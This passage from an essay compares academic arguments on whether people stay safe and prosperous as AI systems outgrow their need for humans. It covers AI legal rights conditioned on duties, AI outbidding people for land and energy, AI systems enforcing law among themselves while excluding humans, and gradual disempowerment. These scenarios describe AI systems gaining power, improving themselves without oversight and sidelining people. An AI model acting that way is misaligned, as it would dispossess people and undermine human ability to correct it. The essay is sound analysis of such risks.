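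The same rights could help a system get there, because it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make its rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight and not buying political influence. Courts would base penalties on how much a violation helped the system gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. People could also prepare to cripple production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might harm AI systems much more than it harmed people. In Mohseni's model, this would be a way to keep *γ* high.

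Mohseni replies that these rights support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and that the gains from trading with people disappear as the AI stops needing them. Salib and Goldstein ask whether AI would prefer trade to war, while Mohseni asks whether people would end up better off than before AI. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to, since peace could last a long time on terms that left people steadily poorer.

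### Too weak to be worth harming

Barnett also supports legal rights for AI, and argues that becoming irrelevant could make people safer, because AI would have less reason to harm people as they lost influence, even though it could do so more easily. Hunter-gatherers seldom get in the way of anyone's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to act against them. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

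This is a good reason to doubt that AI would set out to exterminate people, but people can suffer without anyone wanting to harm them. Barnett considers wild animals, which die when people clear forests, and doubts that AI would treat people that way. Mohseni accepts that people keep their baseline if the AI takes nothing they have, but points out that it could ruin them by outbidding them for land and energy. The Kiowa were no danger to the United States in 1900, but Congress still opened their reservation to settlers who wanted the land.

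People may also want more than material comfort. Mohseni finds that if they also value being able to correct the AI, it has to care about them to some extent, even if its goal is satiable. The more effective their corrections are, the more the AI has to care, because it gives up more by allowing them. Barnett, however, would think AI worth creating if it gave people just a comfortable retirement.

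### A law that AI systems need too

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares people living among AI systems to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell there, so they mainly need its inhabitants to respect property. Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether AI systems share their values and more about whether everyone lives under the same law. If the systems keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people, then people's savings could buy them a comfortable life in a vast economy, though not a central place in it.

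Of these replies, Hanson's best answers the fear that AI systems will agree to leave people out. Systems that rely on property law would have something to lose by breaking it, even if they didn't care about the weakest people it protects. Mohseni objects that someone has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is an AI system, people depend on whether it cares about them, and if the law is a constraint inside the AI, that constraint is a form of alignment. But Mohseni overlooks the possibility that selfish systems would enforce the law on one another because each needs it, as the groups in Weingast's model do.

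Even if a balance among AI systems led them to uphold the law among themselves, they might not have to extend it to people. American courts enforced contracts between citizens for more than a century while Congress broke treaties with Indian nations, and neither practice did much to undermine the other. AI systems could likewise exclude people. Excluding them might be harder if people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies through the same registers, because cancelling some owners' shares could alarm the rest.

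### States that no longer need their people

People could lose their protection without any AI system turning against them. In Mohseni's summary, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. That reason disappears once machines supply both. A government would have less need to educate its citizens or listen to them, and a company with no human workers or customers would have no need to please people.

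Oil-rich countries provide some precedent. Mohseni cites work by the political scientist Michael Ross to support the claim that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Well-established laws and elections might slow a similar loss of accountability under AI.

Some people would keep their leverage much longer than others. In an example Mohseni computed, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as chips. This group stays above its baseline without any goodwill from the AI until the AI can produce more than 92 percent of its output without the group's help. The rest of the population needs the AI to give its welfare a weight of 0.81 when the AI is only half independent. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the majority has more to lose in a conflict and less bargaining power. One reason for assuming less bargaining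 power is that the majority's members can easily replace one another, so they undercut each other's demands unless they act together.

A balance among AI systems would do little to protect people. Several states or companies could each have a powerful system that obeyed its owners perfectly. Those systems could prevent any one owner from conquering the others, but the owners might still not need the people they ruled.
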